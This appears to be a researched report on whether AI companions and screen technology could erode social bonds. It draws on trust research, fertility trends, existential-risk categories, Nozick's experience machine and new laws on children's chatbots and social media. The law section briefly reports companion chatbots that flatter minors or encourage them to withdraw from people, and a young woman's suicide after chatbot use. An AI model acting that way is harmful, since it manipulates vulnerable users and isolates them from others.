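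Other research suggests that social bonds play a small part in civil war. James Fearon and David Laitin examined 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 and found that poverty, large populations, mountainous terrain and weak governments were good predictors of war. Among equally poor countries, those with more ethnic or religious groups were no more likely to have a civil war. Fearon and Laitin did not measure trust between people, but their results suggest that a rich state with a competent police force can keep a great deal of mutual dislike from turning into war.

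Some societies have lived with little trust for generations. In every round of the World Values Survey since the early 1990s, fewer than one Brazilian in ten has said that most people can be trusted. Brazil has had a military dictatorship and has a high murder rate, but it has remained one country for two centuries. It holds national elections and exports food to much of the world. In the 1950s the political scientist Edward Banfield described a town in southern Italy where people hardly cooperated outside the immediate family. Southern Italy has grown far richer since then, though it is still poorer than the north.

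These cases are good evidence that a society can survive with low trust, but weaker evidence about what happens when trust falls. Brazilians and southern Italians have had a long time to find substitutes for trust, such as large families, patrons and personal favours. Danes, who trust strangers enough to leave sleeping babies in prams outside cafes, might cope badly if trust suddenly fell to the level in São Paulo.

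### When strong bonds do the damage

The trust within close communities that made it easier to rebuild Tokyo after the earthquake also made it easier to organise a massacre of outsiders. Within hours of the earthquake, rumours spread that Koreans were poisoning wells and setting fires. Neighbours formed vigilante groups, stopped passers-by to test their accents and, with some help from soldiers and police, murdered Koreans. Estimates of the number killed run into the thousands.

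After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, Aldrich found a milder version of this in south-east India. Villages with strong councils dealt effectively with aid agencies and got more help, but the councils often left Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste system), widows and migrants off their aid lists. In both cases, people had strong ties within their group (bonding ties) and few beyond it (bridging ties).

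Cohesion can be dangerous on a larger scale too. In Turchin's account, a people hardened by life on a frontier develops high asabiya and goes on to build an empire. The Mongols' solidarity was a disaster for the cities they sacked, and war between great powers today could kill far more people. People who would rather stay at home with AI companions might be harder to mobilise for such a war, though this protection would shrink if machines did the fighting. Whether stronger social bonds would guard against catastrophe therefore depends partly on who is left outside them.

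### Fewer couples, fewer children

A society could also fail by shrinking. Women around the world had about five children each on average in the 1960s, 2.7 in 2000 and 2.2 in 2024. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and South Korea's rate in 2024 was 0.75. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. In another forecast, published in *The Lancet*, global fertility falls to 1.8 by 2050 and 1.6 by 2100. Hanson treats this decline in fertility as a leading symptom of cultural drift.

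Most of the fall in fertility came before smartphones, as more children survived and women gained schooling, jobs and contraception. Technology is a more plausible cause of the recent drop in countries where families were already small. Much of that drop reflects a decline in the number of couples. The journalist John Burn-Murdoch wrote in the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that American fertility would have risen over the previous decade if rates of marriage and cohabitation had stayed the same. He suspected phones, because couples had become less common in very different countries as phones came into use. Rents, education and women's expectations of men changed over the same years, so the timing alone doesn't show that phones were the cause.

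Studies of particular technologies point in different directions.

| Technology | Researchers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Television soap operas, Brazil | La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea | Women in areas that received them were about 5 per cent less likely to give birth in a given year |
| Broadband, United States | Guldi and Herbst | It explained at least 7 per cent of the fall in teenage births from 1999 to 2007 |
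| Broadband, Germany | Billari, Giuntella and Stella | Highly educated women aged 25 to 45 had more children |
| Computer games, United States | South and Lei | More gaming went with part of the fall in casual sex among young men |

Only the last of these looks much like displacement. The Brazilian soap operas showed glamorous characters with few or no children, so they probably changed what women wanted rather than how they spent their evenings. The German researchers, who used quirks of the telephone network to separate cause from effect, think broadband helped mothers to work from home. South and Lei found that young men were also drinking less and living with their parents more. Casual sex is also only loosely connected with having children. Most people regard fewer teenage births as a gain. The internet also brings couples together. In a survey by Michael Rosenfeld and his colleagues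 at Stanford, 39 per cent of American heterosexual couples who met in 2017 had met online.

AI companions could have a larger effect than any of these, because they offer a substitute for a partner and not just for time spent with one. But these studies cannot show whether they will. A man who spends five years with an AI girlfriend might otherwise have married in that time, or he might have stayed single anyway.

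If women everywhere had 1.6 children on average, each generation would be about three quarters the size of the one before. With 30 years to a generation, 10 billion people would become about 4 billion after one century and 660 million after three, roughly the number alive around 1700. Countries would have many old people to support and fewer people to do research or maintain roads, although capable machines could do much of both. The best evidence that population decline might not correct itself comes from the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, who point out that in 26 countries with good records, women's average number of births over a lifetime has fallen below 1.9 and has never returned to replacement level.

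The oldest of these declines has lasted only a few generations, which is still little evidence for a forecast of centuries. The forecast is also uncertain because groups that keep having large families make up a larger share of each new generation. A fall to 660 million could be a catastrophe if it left societies unable to maintain what they depend on, but people would see it coming for a hundred years or more. It would be existential only if it never stopped or if the survivors could never recover. A smaller population would not be a disaster in itself. The world of 1700 had a similar population and was poor because people lacked knowledge that future generations would presumably still have.

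### Adding to a risk that already exists

Weak bonds seldom seem to destroy a society on their own, so the better argument is that they are a risk factor, making other disasters more likely. The forum series also makes this argument, claiming that a country that is falling apart will lack the competence to handle dangerous technology. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* likewise lists conflict that erodes international trust, and damage to people's ability to reason about the world, as risk factors.

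To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that there is a 20 per cent chance of a severe shock this century, and that a trusting society's response would fail 10 per cent of the time and a distrustful society's 20 per cent of the time.

| Society | Chance of shock | Chance the response fails | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Distrustful | 20% | 20% | 4% |

The loss of trust doubles the risk, although the distrustful society still gets through four shocks in five.

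But the calculation compares two whole societies, and technology may explain only a little of the difference between them. Television seems to have lowered trust somewhat in Java, but early broadband had no detectable effect on it in Britain. If AI moved a society a tenth of the way from trusting to distrustful, the response would fail 11 per cent of the time and the total risk would rise from 2 to 2.2 per cent. If only one failure in 50 were permanent, the added existential risk would be 0.004 percentage points.

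The calculation also assumes that trust does not affect how often shocks happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* argues that once institutions and trust have weakened far enough, even a modest disturbance can set off a chain of failures. More events would then be dangerous to a distrustful society. If its chance of a dangerous shock were 30 per cent instead of 20, its total risk would be 6 per cent. Strong cohesion could also raise a trusting society's risk by making wars more likely. With a 40 per cent chance of a severe shock, a trusting society would face a total risk of 4 per cent, the same as the distrustful society in the table.

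The risk of catastrophe also depends on how many societies weaken at once. *From Regions to the World* finds that severe crises have historically been regional, so other places could trade, take in refugees and preserve what the stricken region had lost. Technologies such as phones and AI companions can spread to nearly every country within a few years. If such a technology weakened social bonds in all of them and a pandemic then struck, there might be no unaffected neighbour to send help.

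## If people prefer virtual lives, is anything lost?

Suppose the pandemic never comes, and the town from the opening picture carries on for centuries, as do thousands like it. Machines grow the food and repair the roads, and residents say in every survey that they are content. They still spend their evenings alone, each with a series and a companion that software made for them. Nothing collapses, and nobody forces them to live this way. Anyone who calls this a catastrophe has to explain what these people have lost, and why neither they nor their descendants could get it back.

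### When a comfortable world could count as a catastrophe

In 2002, Bostrom sorted existential risks into four kinds, three of which people could survive. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, his term for a society of greatly enhanced beings. In a "shriek", posthumanity arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

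One of Bostrom's examples of a crunch resembles the town. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, drugs and conditioning keep people happy in fixed roles. Bostrom imagines a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to preserve such a society forever. He adds that other static societies might also block progress permanently. He thought crunches were much less likely than bangs.

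*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced these kinds with categories based on technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that is feasible. Humanity could die out before that point, stop permanently short of it, reach it in a badly flawed way, or reach it with good prospects and ruin them later. The contented town could be a case of stopping short if people stopped inventing things, or of flawed maturity if machines went on inventing while people amused themselves. A flaw counts only if nobody can feasibly fix it and it leaves people with a small part of the value they could have had. One of Bostrom's examples is a future full of very happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient. Someone worried about the town might say that ingredient is other people, though Bostrom does not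 name it.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) uses the term "unrecoverable dystopia" for a civilisation that is intact but locked into a form with little or no value. According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopia, he distinguishes three kinds by whether none, some or most of the people in such a world want it. Each kind would need different conditions to last.

| Outcome | How it might look in the town | What would have to stay true for it to last |
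|---|---|---|
| Permanent stagnation (Bostrom) | People lose interest in discovery, and technology stops well short of its limits | No group anywhere starts again, or a regime stops those who try |
| Flawed realisation (Bostrom) | Machines master every technology, and people use it for solitary amusement | Nobody can feasibly change how people use it |
| Undesired dystopia (Ord) | Everyone would like the choir back, but no one will go alone | People never find a way to act together |
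| Enforced dystopia (Ord) | A few rulers keep everyone else at home | The rulers defeat every revolt and pass on their power |
| Desired dystopia (Ord) | Most people want to stay at home | Each new generation wants the same, or cannot choose anything else |

The emptied hall in the earlier model, which everyone would have liked to fill again, is a small undesired dystopia. The contented town is closer to a desired one because hardly anyone wants to end its solitary way of life, but that life can last only if people not yet born want it too. If, for illustration, each generation had a 10 per cent chance of returning to a more sociable life, the chance of solitary life lasting ten generations would be about 35 per cent (0.9 to the power of 10). The chance of it lasting a hundred generations, or roughly 3,000 years, would be about one in 38,000.

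Bostrom similarly argues that technology is less likely to stay at a middling level the longer the period one considers. The town would be a permanent failure only if the chance of turning back fell close to zero, for instance because people could no longer imagine or organise another way of life.

A world can also last for ever without being bad. According to the EA Forum, what counts as a dystopia depends on one's moral theory. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, might think humanity had failed even if everyone lived for ever like the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because far greater happiness was possible. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might be quite satisfied with the town.

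### Nozick's experience machine

Many people feel that the town would lack something even if everyone in it were happy. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, tested this feeling by asking readers to imagine floating in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate their brains to give them any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Each person comes out briefly every two years to choose the next two years of experiences, but while in the tank believes that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them.

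If only experiences matter, it is hard to see why anyone would refuse to enter the tank. Nozick thought people would, and offered three reasons. They want to do things, not just feel as though they are doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but he thought there was no answer to whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

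An obvious reply is to improve the machine, so Nozick imagined a transformation machine, which turns users into whatever sort of person they want to be, and a result machine, which produces in the world whatever they would have achieved. He was most disturbed that all these machines live people's lives for them.

He returned to the subject in 1989 and asked whether people would plug in for the rest of their lives. He added that each user would be alone in a private illusion. He found a machine that gave everyone matching parts of the same illusion less objectionable, but still objectionable, because people want both reality and someone to share it with. He did not object to short visits.

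Unlike the person in Nozick's tank, the woman in the opening picture knows that her companion is a program, really does cook or work when she chooses to, and can switch the series off. His complaint about deception therefore hardly applies to her, but his complaint about being alone does, because nobody else has seen the series she watches.

### Would people really refuse?

For decades, philosophers thought Nozick's thought experiment decisively refuted the view that only experiences matter to how well someone's life goes. Most readers do refuse to enter the machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's original version to 79 students in New Zealand, and 84 per cent preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that broke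 the rules of the thought experiment, such as a fear that the machine would go wrong.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that many people were simply attached to the life they already had. In an experiment published in 2010, he reversed the choice. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses appears at your door one Saturday morning. He apologises that your whole life has been a computer program and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

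De Brigard gave each of three versions of the story to 24 students. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only three of the 24 chose it. About half chose reality when they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and about half also did when the story did not describe their real life. Most students should have left the machine in every version if they cared above all about reality, and Monaco should have been much more popular than an unknown life if they cared only about pleasure. De Brigard concluded that status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are, explains part of the usual response to Nozick. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds risk aversion as a possible influence.

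The prison version proves little, because Nozick had excluded comparisons with terrible alternatives. The other two are better evidence, although the groups were very small. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that people who leave the machine lose everyone they know. If someone chooses to stay, he argued, her attachment to her husband and friends may be reasonable, even if they turn out to be digital.

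Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tried to reduce status quo bias by asking whether a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in an experience machine, should enter one for good. Neither choice was a clear break with his past, and 55 per cent chose the machine. Support for reality was about 40 percentage points lower than in Nozick's version, but only some of that difference has to do with the status quo. Weijers attributes 16 points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to dividing Boris's past evenly between reality and the machine.

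In the same talk, Weijers reported a later survey that matters more for the town. He asked 140 Americans whether it would be best for themselves to accept a permanent place in a machine with simulated versions of their friends but no real people. Forty-two per cent said they should accept. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again, 68 per cent said they should accept.

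In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) takes this to mean that people matter more to us than reality does. It also means that a high rate of acceptance would prove little, because about a quarter of people seem to refuse the machine while their friends are outside and accept it once their friends have entered it. As with the emptied hall, some of them would have been happier if nobody had started using the machine.

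Other versions suggest that people object less to artificial pleasure than to losing touch with the world. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful but leaves them aware of their surroundings, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. When Richard Rowland described two equally pleasant lives, one real and one in a machine, more than 90 per cent of respondents said that a stranger should choose the real one. He did not let them answer that the lives were equally good, so his figure is probably too high.

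These results undermine the claim that almost nobody would give up reality for pleasure. There is still plenty of evidence that people value real relationships, and some evidence that they value reality itself. The results cannot settle whether people are right to value these things, because most people could be mistaken about what makes a life good, just as they could be mistaken about wealth.

### Can a virtual life be a real one?

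The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that a virtual life is not an illusion, because virtual objects are real things made of digital information. They exist in a computer's memory, affect what people do, and continue to exist when a particular user logs out. On this view, someone who builds a house in a virtual world has really built something.

Chalmers thinks virtual worlds of this kind avoid most of Nozick's objections. Nozick's tank delivers experiences that its user selected in advance, but a person in a virtual world makes choices while she is there and usually knows where she is. She can be generous or cowardly. Virtual worlds are artificial, but so are cities, and people lead meaningful lives in cities. He accepts that current virtual worlds leave out much, including most of what people do with their bodies, but he sees no reason in principle why a life in one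 could not be as good as a life outside.

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, goes further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks machines will come to do most useful work better than people can, and that people should welcome this and spend their lives on pursuits that resemble games. He draws on Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A climber, for example, chooses to climb a mountain even though she could take a helicopter to the summit. Reaching the top matters little to anyone else, but it takes skill, courage and patience. Danaher's sense of "virtual" includes activities that don't involve a computer, such as playing for the town's football club.

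Chess supports Danaher's case. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, yet enormous numbers of people still find the game worth playing. But Danaher accepts that his utopia would involve a loss, since people would no longer be the ones who cure diseases or make the great discoveries. Someone who thinks a good life needs achievements that other people depend on will find his games a poor replacement.

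### Other people online, or only machines?

Neither defence shows that a life among machines is as good as a life among people. Suppose the town's altos moved away and the choir began to meet in a virtual hall. The singers would still have to turn up and listen to one another, and they would notice if someone was ill. Everything Chalmers claims for virtual worlds seems to hold for this choir. A resident who sings every night with nine generated voices is also doing something real, and may become a better singer. But if she misses a week, nobody will ask where she was unless a designer has programmed the voices to ask.

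Chalmers himself accepts that only some virtual things are real examples of their kind. A virtual calculator is a real calculator because it calculates, but a virtual kitten is not a real kitten. An AI companion could be like either, depending on what one thinks friendship requires. A program can be a friend if that only takes remembering your troubles and giving good advice, but if a friend must also care what happens to you, a program without any feelings can only imitate one.

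Nozick asked his readers to imagine a man whose children seem to love him but secretly detest him. The man is happy, but he wanted their love, not just the belief that he had it. Someone who knows that her AI companion feels nothing isn't deceived, but the companion still doesn't love her. If some AI systems turn out to have feelings, they might provide real companionship, although it would be a strange friendship if a company had designed the friend never to leave.

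### Many communities instead of one

Someone could accept that solitary life is worse for most people and still object to calling the town a failure, because people differ. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argues that no single way of life could be best for everyone. He proposes a framework in which people can found any community they like and nobody has to stay. A community could ban private property or require daily prayer, as long as its members joined freely. He contrasts "design devices", which try to work out the ideal society in advance, with "filter devices", which let people try many societies and abandon those that fail.

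On this view, fragmentation is good. A country whose members have little culture in common may contain many groups that have each found what suits them. Hanson wants deeper variety so that some cultures survive, whereas Nozick wants people to be able to live as they choose. Either approach could keep the loss of shared life from becoming permanent, because as long as some communities keep up a shared life in person, others can see it and return to it.

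Nozick relates his framework to the economic concept of the core. An arrangement is in the core if no group of people could all do better by leaving and setting up on their own. Leaving as a group matters because nobody gains by being the first to go to an empty hall, whereas a few hundred residents who left together could found a town with a full one. People who hardly know their neighbours would find such a move difficult to organise.

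The framework also helps little if culture fragments until each person watches something made only for her. Someone who tires of a monastery can join a fishing village, but a viewer who tires of a series that software wrote for her can move to a community only if other people have kept some going. Otherwise, she can only ask for a different series.

Nozick recognised that children are a harder case, because they did not choose the community they live in. He thought they must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, even if their parents think it vital that they don't. The homeschoolers in the year 3000 would fail this condition, because an AI tutor would check every message their children receive.

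The U.S. Supreme Court faced a milder version of the problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the court had heard from only one of the children involved, and another might have wanted to become a pianist or an astronaut. Amish teenagers can at least see other people driving past, but a child whose lessons, stories and friends all come from one AI system might never learn that other ways of living exist.

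### Is a wasted life only a matter of degree?

Kulveit's list of ways that AI-made culture could go wrong includes people becoming convinced that they should plug into experience machines. In a comment on *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, the reader in Belgium who invented Amy, Bob and Charles replies that such waste is "all a scale" and no special crisis. He would rather help people and governments make wiser decisions in general.

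Bostrom's figures strengthen this objection. He estimates that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives if a billion people lived on it at a time for a billion years. If people settled the reachable parts of the universe, there could be 10³⁴ years of human life, or about 10³² lives of a hundred years each. If people stayed sociable but never left Earth, only one in 10¹⁶ of those possible lives would be lived. Anyone who calls the solitary town an existential catastrophe because it wastes humanity's potential would have to say the same of a sociable town whose people never left Earth.

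The objection is right about how much value a choice wastes, but it also matters whether people can reverse the choice. Someone who spends an evening badly can spend the next one differently. Bostrom argues that people may be badly confused about what is valuable, so they should preserve their ability to find out and change direction. He writes that even a perfectly reliable genie that granted humanity one agreed wish would be dangerous, because the future that looked best when people chose it might turn out to be dismal. Virtual lives would be especially alarming if they took away this ability, for example if AI-made culture controlled people's preferences so completely that nobody could reconsider them. Otherwise, they belong on the reader's scale of wasted value.

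### People who choose and people who come later

A woman who leaves a choir to spend her evenings with a virtual companion knows what she is giving up. John Stuart Mill held that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both, and she has. If she says she is happier, others have little reason to contradict her. They may still complain about what they lose by her absence, but that loss is separate from any harm she does to herself.

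Her daughter has never sung with anyone, so she cannot make the comparison. When she tells a survey that she is content, her answer is weaker evidence that nothing is missing. The same is true of a girl who grows up in a town full of choirs and has never tried a virtual life, and no generation chooses the customs it is born into. But trying the alternative would probably be easier for the girl from the choir town. She could try a virtual companion in an afternoon, while the daughter might need years to learn how to make friends and would have to find people willing to meet her. Nobody has yet followed children for long enough to know how large this difference would be.

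It is also hard to say whom a lasting change would harm. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large social changes affect who is born, because they affect which people meet and when they have children. The daughter might not have existed if her parents had spent their evenings at choir practice. If her life is worth living, she cannot say that she would have been better off in the other town. Parfit thought that an outcome could still be worse if the people in it live less well than others would have lived in their place. On that view, the contented town could be a great loss even if no one in it has been wronged.

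A society could let adults live as they please but require children to spend part of every week together. This would limit adults' freedom too, because some would have to leave home to teach the children skills such as singing.

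## Would societies notice and correct course?

By late 2026, Australia had barred children under 16 from having social media accounts, most American states had restricted phones in schools, and New York had passed a law against chatbots that pose as children's friends. Nobody in the town described at the start of this report campaigns for such measures. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks accounts of slow disaster from AI are unlikely to come true as written because they leave out this kind of public reaction.

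### What could slow the process

Feedback is positive when a change leads to more of the same change, and negative when it leads to something that opposes it. The emptying hall had only positive feedback, since each person who left gave others a reason to leave. A thermostat provides negative feedback by turning the heating on when the room gets cold. Jedlička complains that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues contain plenty of positive feedback about risk and no negative feedback.

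Negative feedback can come from how people interpret events, because they act on what they believe is happening. Customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts if it frightens enough people into acting. Jedlička calls the extreme case a "social singularity", in which the expectation of superhuman AI alone changes society enough to redirect or stop AI's development.

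People also organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Marx's account of industrial society gave workers' movements a reason to act, and so changed the society it described. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI.

Jedlička expects countries to respond differently. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection and regulation, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States has mostly left AI firms alone. A technology that weakens community life in one country may therefore be restricted in another, and people in the first country can see the difference.

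His last source of resistance is reactance, the psychologists' term for the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat. People who feel that an AI system is watching or steering them may turn against it. But closeness can also produce loyalty. In one experiment he cites, young children bonded within days with robots that could not speak but offered warmth and touch. He expects some people to defend AI companions and others to fight them.

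Jedlička is right that a forecast is incomplete if it ignores opposition, but his examples are weaker evidence that opposition succeeds. He accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The Swing Riots may have had more effect through politics. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, the year before Parliament extended the vote.

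The rioters also had an obvious grievance because they were losing winter wages to machines, whereas a man whose AI companion cheers him up every evening can't identify anything he has lost. Resistance also takes organisation, which would become harder as social bonds weakened. People can organise online, as Russians did in 2011, but a movement that needs local meetings will struggle in a town whose residents have stopped attending them.

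Strong resistance could do more damage than the decline it prevents. Printing helped spread the ideas of the Reformation, and Jedlička thinks it plausibly contributed to the religious wars that followed, including the Thirty Years' War, which killed millions of people. He imagines a similar split between "AI-loyalists", who depend on the technology financially or emotionally, and radicals who want to destroy it. A failed revolt could also strengthen the people in charge and delay change for decades. Societies have often escaped technological traps before, but he warns that this record is subject to survivorship bias, because only societies that escaped are still here to look back on it.

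### Laws on AI companions

Lawmakers have reacted to chatbots faster than they did to social media. Australia's social media age limit took effect 15 years after Instagram launched, whereas California passed its first law on AI companions less than three years after ChatGPT's release. Jones Walker's *AI Regulatory Update* (2025) says this law required operators to remind minors at least every three hours that they were talking to an AI and should take a break.

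California replaced that approach for children within a year. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes "Adam's Law", which the governor signed in September 2026. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for no more than an hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and the chatbot cannot keep a lasting memory of their conversations. The memory rule is looser from age 16. Only a parent can change these settings.

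New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, restricts what chatbots can say to minors. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* lists 12 kinds of feature that companies may not offer minors. A chatbot may not claim to have feelings or a personal relationship with the child, flatter the child, or encourage the child to withdraw from other people. Companies must apply the rules to anyone they have not confirmed is an adult, and face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*.

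Chinese regulators went further in December 2025 with draft rules that also covered adults. Companies would have to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and to intervene when a user showed signs of emotional dependence. NTV's *Avrupa, sosyal medyada çocuklara kalkan oluşturuyor. İşte ülke ülke alınan önlemler* (2026) reports that the European Commission has proposed that AI companions be off by default for children, but the European Parliament and member states have yet to agree.

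These laws are too new for good evidence on their effects. Reminders probably do little against displacement, since most users already know they are talking to a machine. More research supports New York's ban on flattery. In a three-week trial, flattering chatbots made people slightly less satisfied with their real social lives. But the law does not define flattery, and Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), doubts that anyone can easily tell ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour.

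Some bereaved parents think such laws are too weak. When Colorado passed a similar one in May 2026, the parents of a young woman who had killed herself after using a chatbot wrote that it would give families a "false sense of safety", according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026).

The American laws put few limits on adults. In New York, the forty-year-old woman in the opening picture could talk to her companion all night, as long as it reminded her every three hours that it was not human. That may be the right balance between protection and liberty, but it means the laws would slow the emptying of the town mainly through their effect on children.

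### Why most Australian teenagers stayed online

Australia's age limit for social media accounts took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts, but does not punish children who do. The country's online safety regulator questioned about 800 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, shortly before the change and again three months later.

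eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share of children with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. But many of them can watch videos without an account, and the share using restricted platforms at all fell only from about 86 to 81 per cent. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age.

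Children spent no more time in person with friends or family than before, and went to community events about as often. The share who used messaging apps every day rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent. Social media use hardly fell, so the survey is a poor test of whether reducing it brings people together. The survey also had no comparison group, and its first round overlapped with the start of the summer holidays.

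A separate survey of 835 teenagers, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), found a social reason for the law's failure. It estimated that about 25 per cent of 14- and 15-year-olds were obeying the ban after four months. Teenagers said they would obey only once two in three of their peers did, and they thought those who obeyed were less popular. Two months later, only about 5 per cent were obeying.

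The weekly gathering in the earlier model likewise failed to restart when too few people came back. A law could succeed if enough teenagers obeyed it at the same time, which would require age checks that work on nearly everyone.

Children's beliefs about their peers changed more than their behaviour did. In the regulator's survey, the share who thought most children their age used social media fell from 85 to 74 per cent, and fewer thought those without it were missing out. Publicity about the law may explain this, and the change came before compliance collapsed. Still, if teenagers stay online because they believe everyone else is there, changing that belief could help a better-enforced law work.

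The Australian government has promised to double the maximum fine, and the regulator is investigating five platforms, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban*. But Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban* summarises three researchers' argument that stricter checks would make more people hand over identity documents and could push young users towards less moderated sites.

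Other countries have followed unevenly. In *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, Perrino (2026) counted more than 60 countries formally exploring age limits in October 2026, but only seven with bans in effect. Malaysia postponed its ban after companies declined to comply, and France's constitutional court struck down a limit of 15. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have rejected or opposed full bans. Biometric Update's *Andorra sets 16 years as minimum age for having a social media* reports that Andorra approved a limit of 16 in late November. This variety supports Jedlička's point about countries and will let researchers compare places with and without a ban.

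Even a powerful state may fail to change how people use a technology. In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and his colleagues examined more than seven billion hours of play by Chinese users and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell afterward. But their data combined all ages, so they could have missed a change among minors.

### Phones in locked pouches

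Schools can do what Australia could not because they can take everyone's phone away at the same time. At least 40 American states have restricted phones in schools since 2023 (Barshay, 2026, *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*). The strictest schools make pupils seal their phones in a magnetic pouch until the end of the day.

In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) compared schools across the country that adopted phone pouches with similar schools that did not. In schools with pouches, teachers' estimates of the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61 to 13 per cent. Suspensions rose by about 16 per cent in the first year and then returned towards normal. Pupils' well-being fell by about 0.2 standard deviations at first, but by the second year after adoption it was about 0.16 standard deviations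 above where it would otherwise have been. That gain would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

The later improvement is encouraging, but the evidence for it comes from schools that adopted pouches early, which may differ from the rest. A short trial could mislead a government, because a researcher who stopped after a year would have concluded that pouches made children unhappy.

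School phone bans have done less for learning. Allcott and colleagues found an average effect on test scores close to zero, with small gains in high schools and small losses in middle schools. *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) used individual scores for 3.3 million pupils and found a gain of about 0.01 standard deviations a year, which the paper equates to one or two weeks of teaching. The gain is tiny, but it would be about half the amount by which American pupils' scores were falling each year before the pandemic. TPR's *Do school cellphone bans work?* (2026) notes that the gain seemed to continue for at least three years.

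These studies did not measure whether pupils make more friends or join more clubs. Pupils also get their phones back in the afternoon, and at home they would have to choose an activity such as choir over a screen. The 74's *Phone bans improve learning, study finds* (2026) reports that even people who want further restrictions admit how little is known about phone use at home.

### Technology that looks for agreement

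Engineers have also tried to build systems that bring people's views together. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members criticise the draft with the widest predicted support, and the system then revises it.

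In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred statements written by an AI mediator to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their opinions tended to move closer together. The human mediators were not professionals, so skilled ones might have done better. The winning statements also gave weight to the minority's objections, which should reassure anyone who fears that AI will make all opinions alike.

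The participants wrote to a machine and never had to talk to one another. A town council could use such a tool to settle where a new road should go, but the residents would not get to know their neighbours. Mediation might therefore preserve some of the cooperation a society needs without reducing isolation.

Social media companies can look for agreement in another way, by showing people posts that appeal to users who normally disagree. X uses this principle for Community Notes, in which users write corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. Its formula is, in simplified form:

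predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The system estimates viewpoints and slants from past ratings, without asking raters about their politics. A note appears publicly only if its helpfulness is high after the last term has accounted for partisan approval. Suppose nine left-wing raters approve of a note and one right-wing rater rejects it, giving an approval rate of 90 per cent. If a left-wing viewpoint counts as +1, a right-wing one counts as −1, and the first two terms are zero, the note gets a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5. A note that 80 per cent of each side approves of gets a helpfulness of 0.8 and no slant, so it ranks higher despite its lower approval rate.

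In a 2025 study of Community Notes, which let users of X add context to misleading posts, Isaac Slaughter and his co-authors found that once a note appeared on a post, people reposted it about 46 per cent less than they otherwise would have. But most proposed notes never appear, because too few people from different sides agree on them, and those that do appear often arrive after most of the post's audience has seen it.

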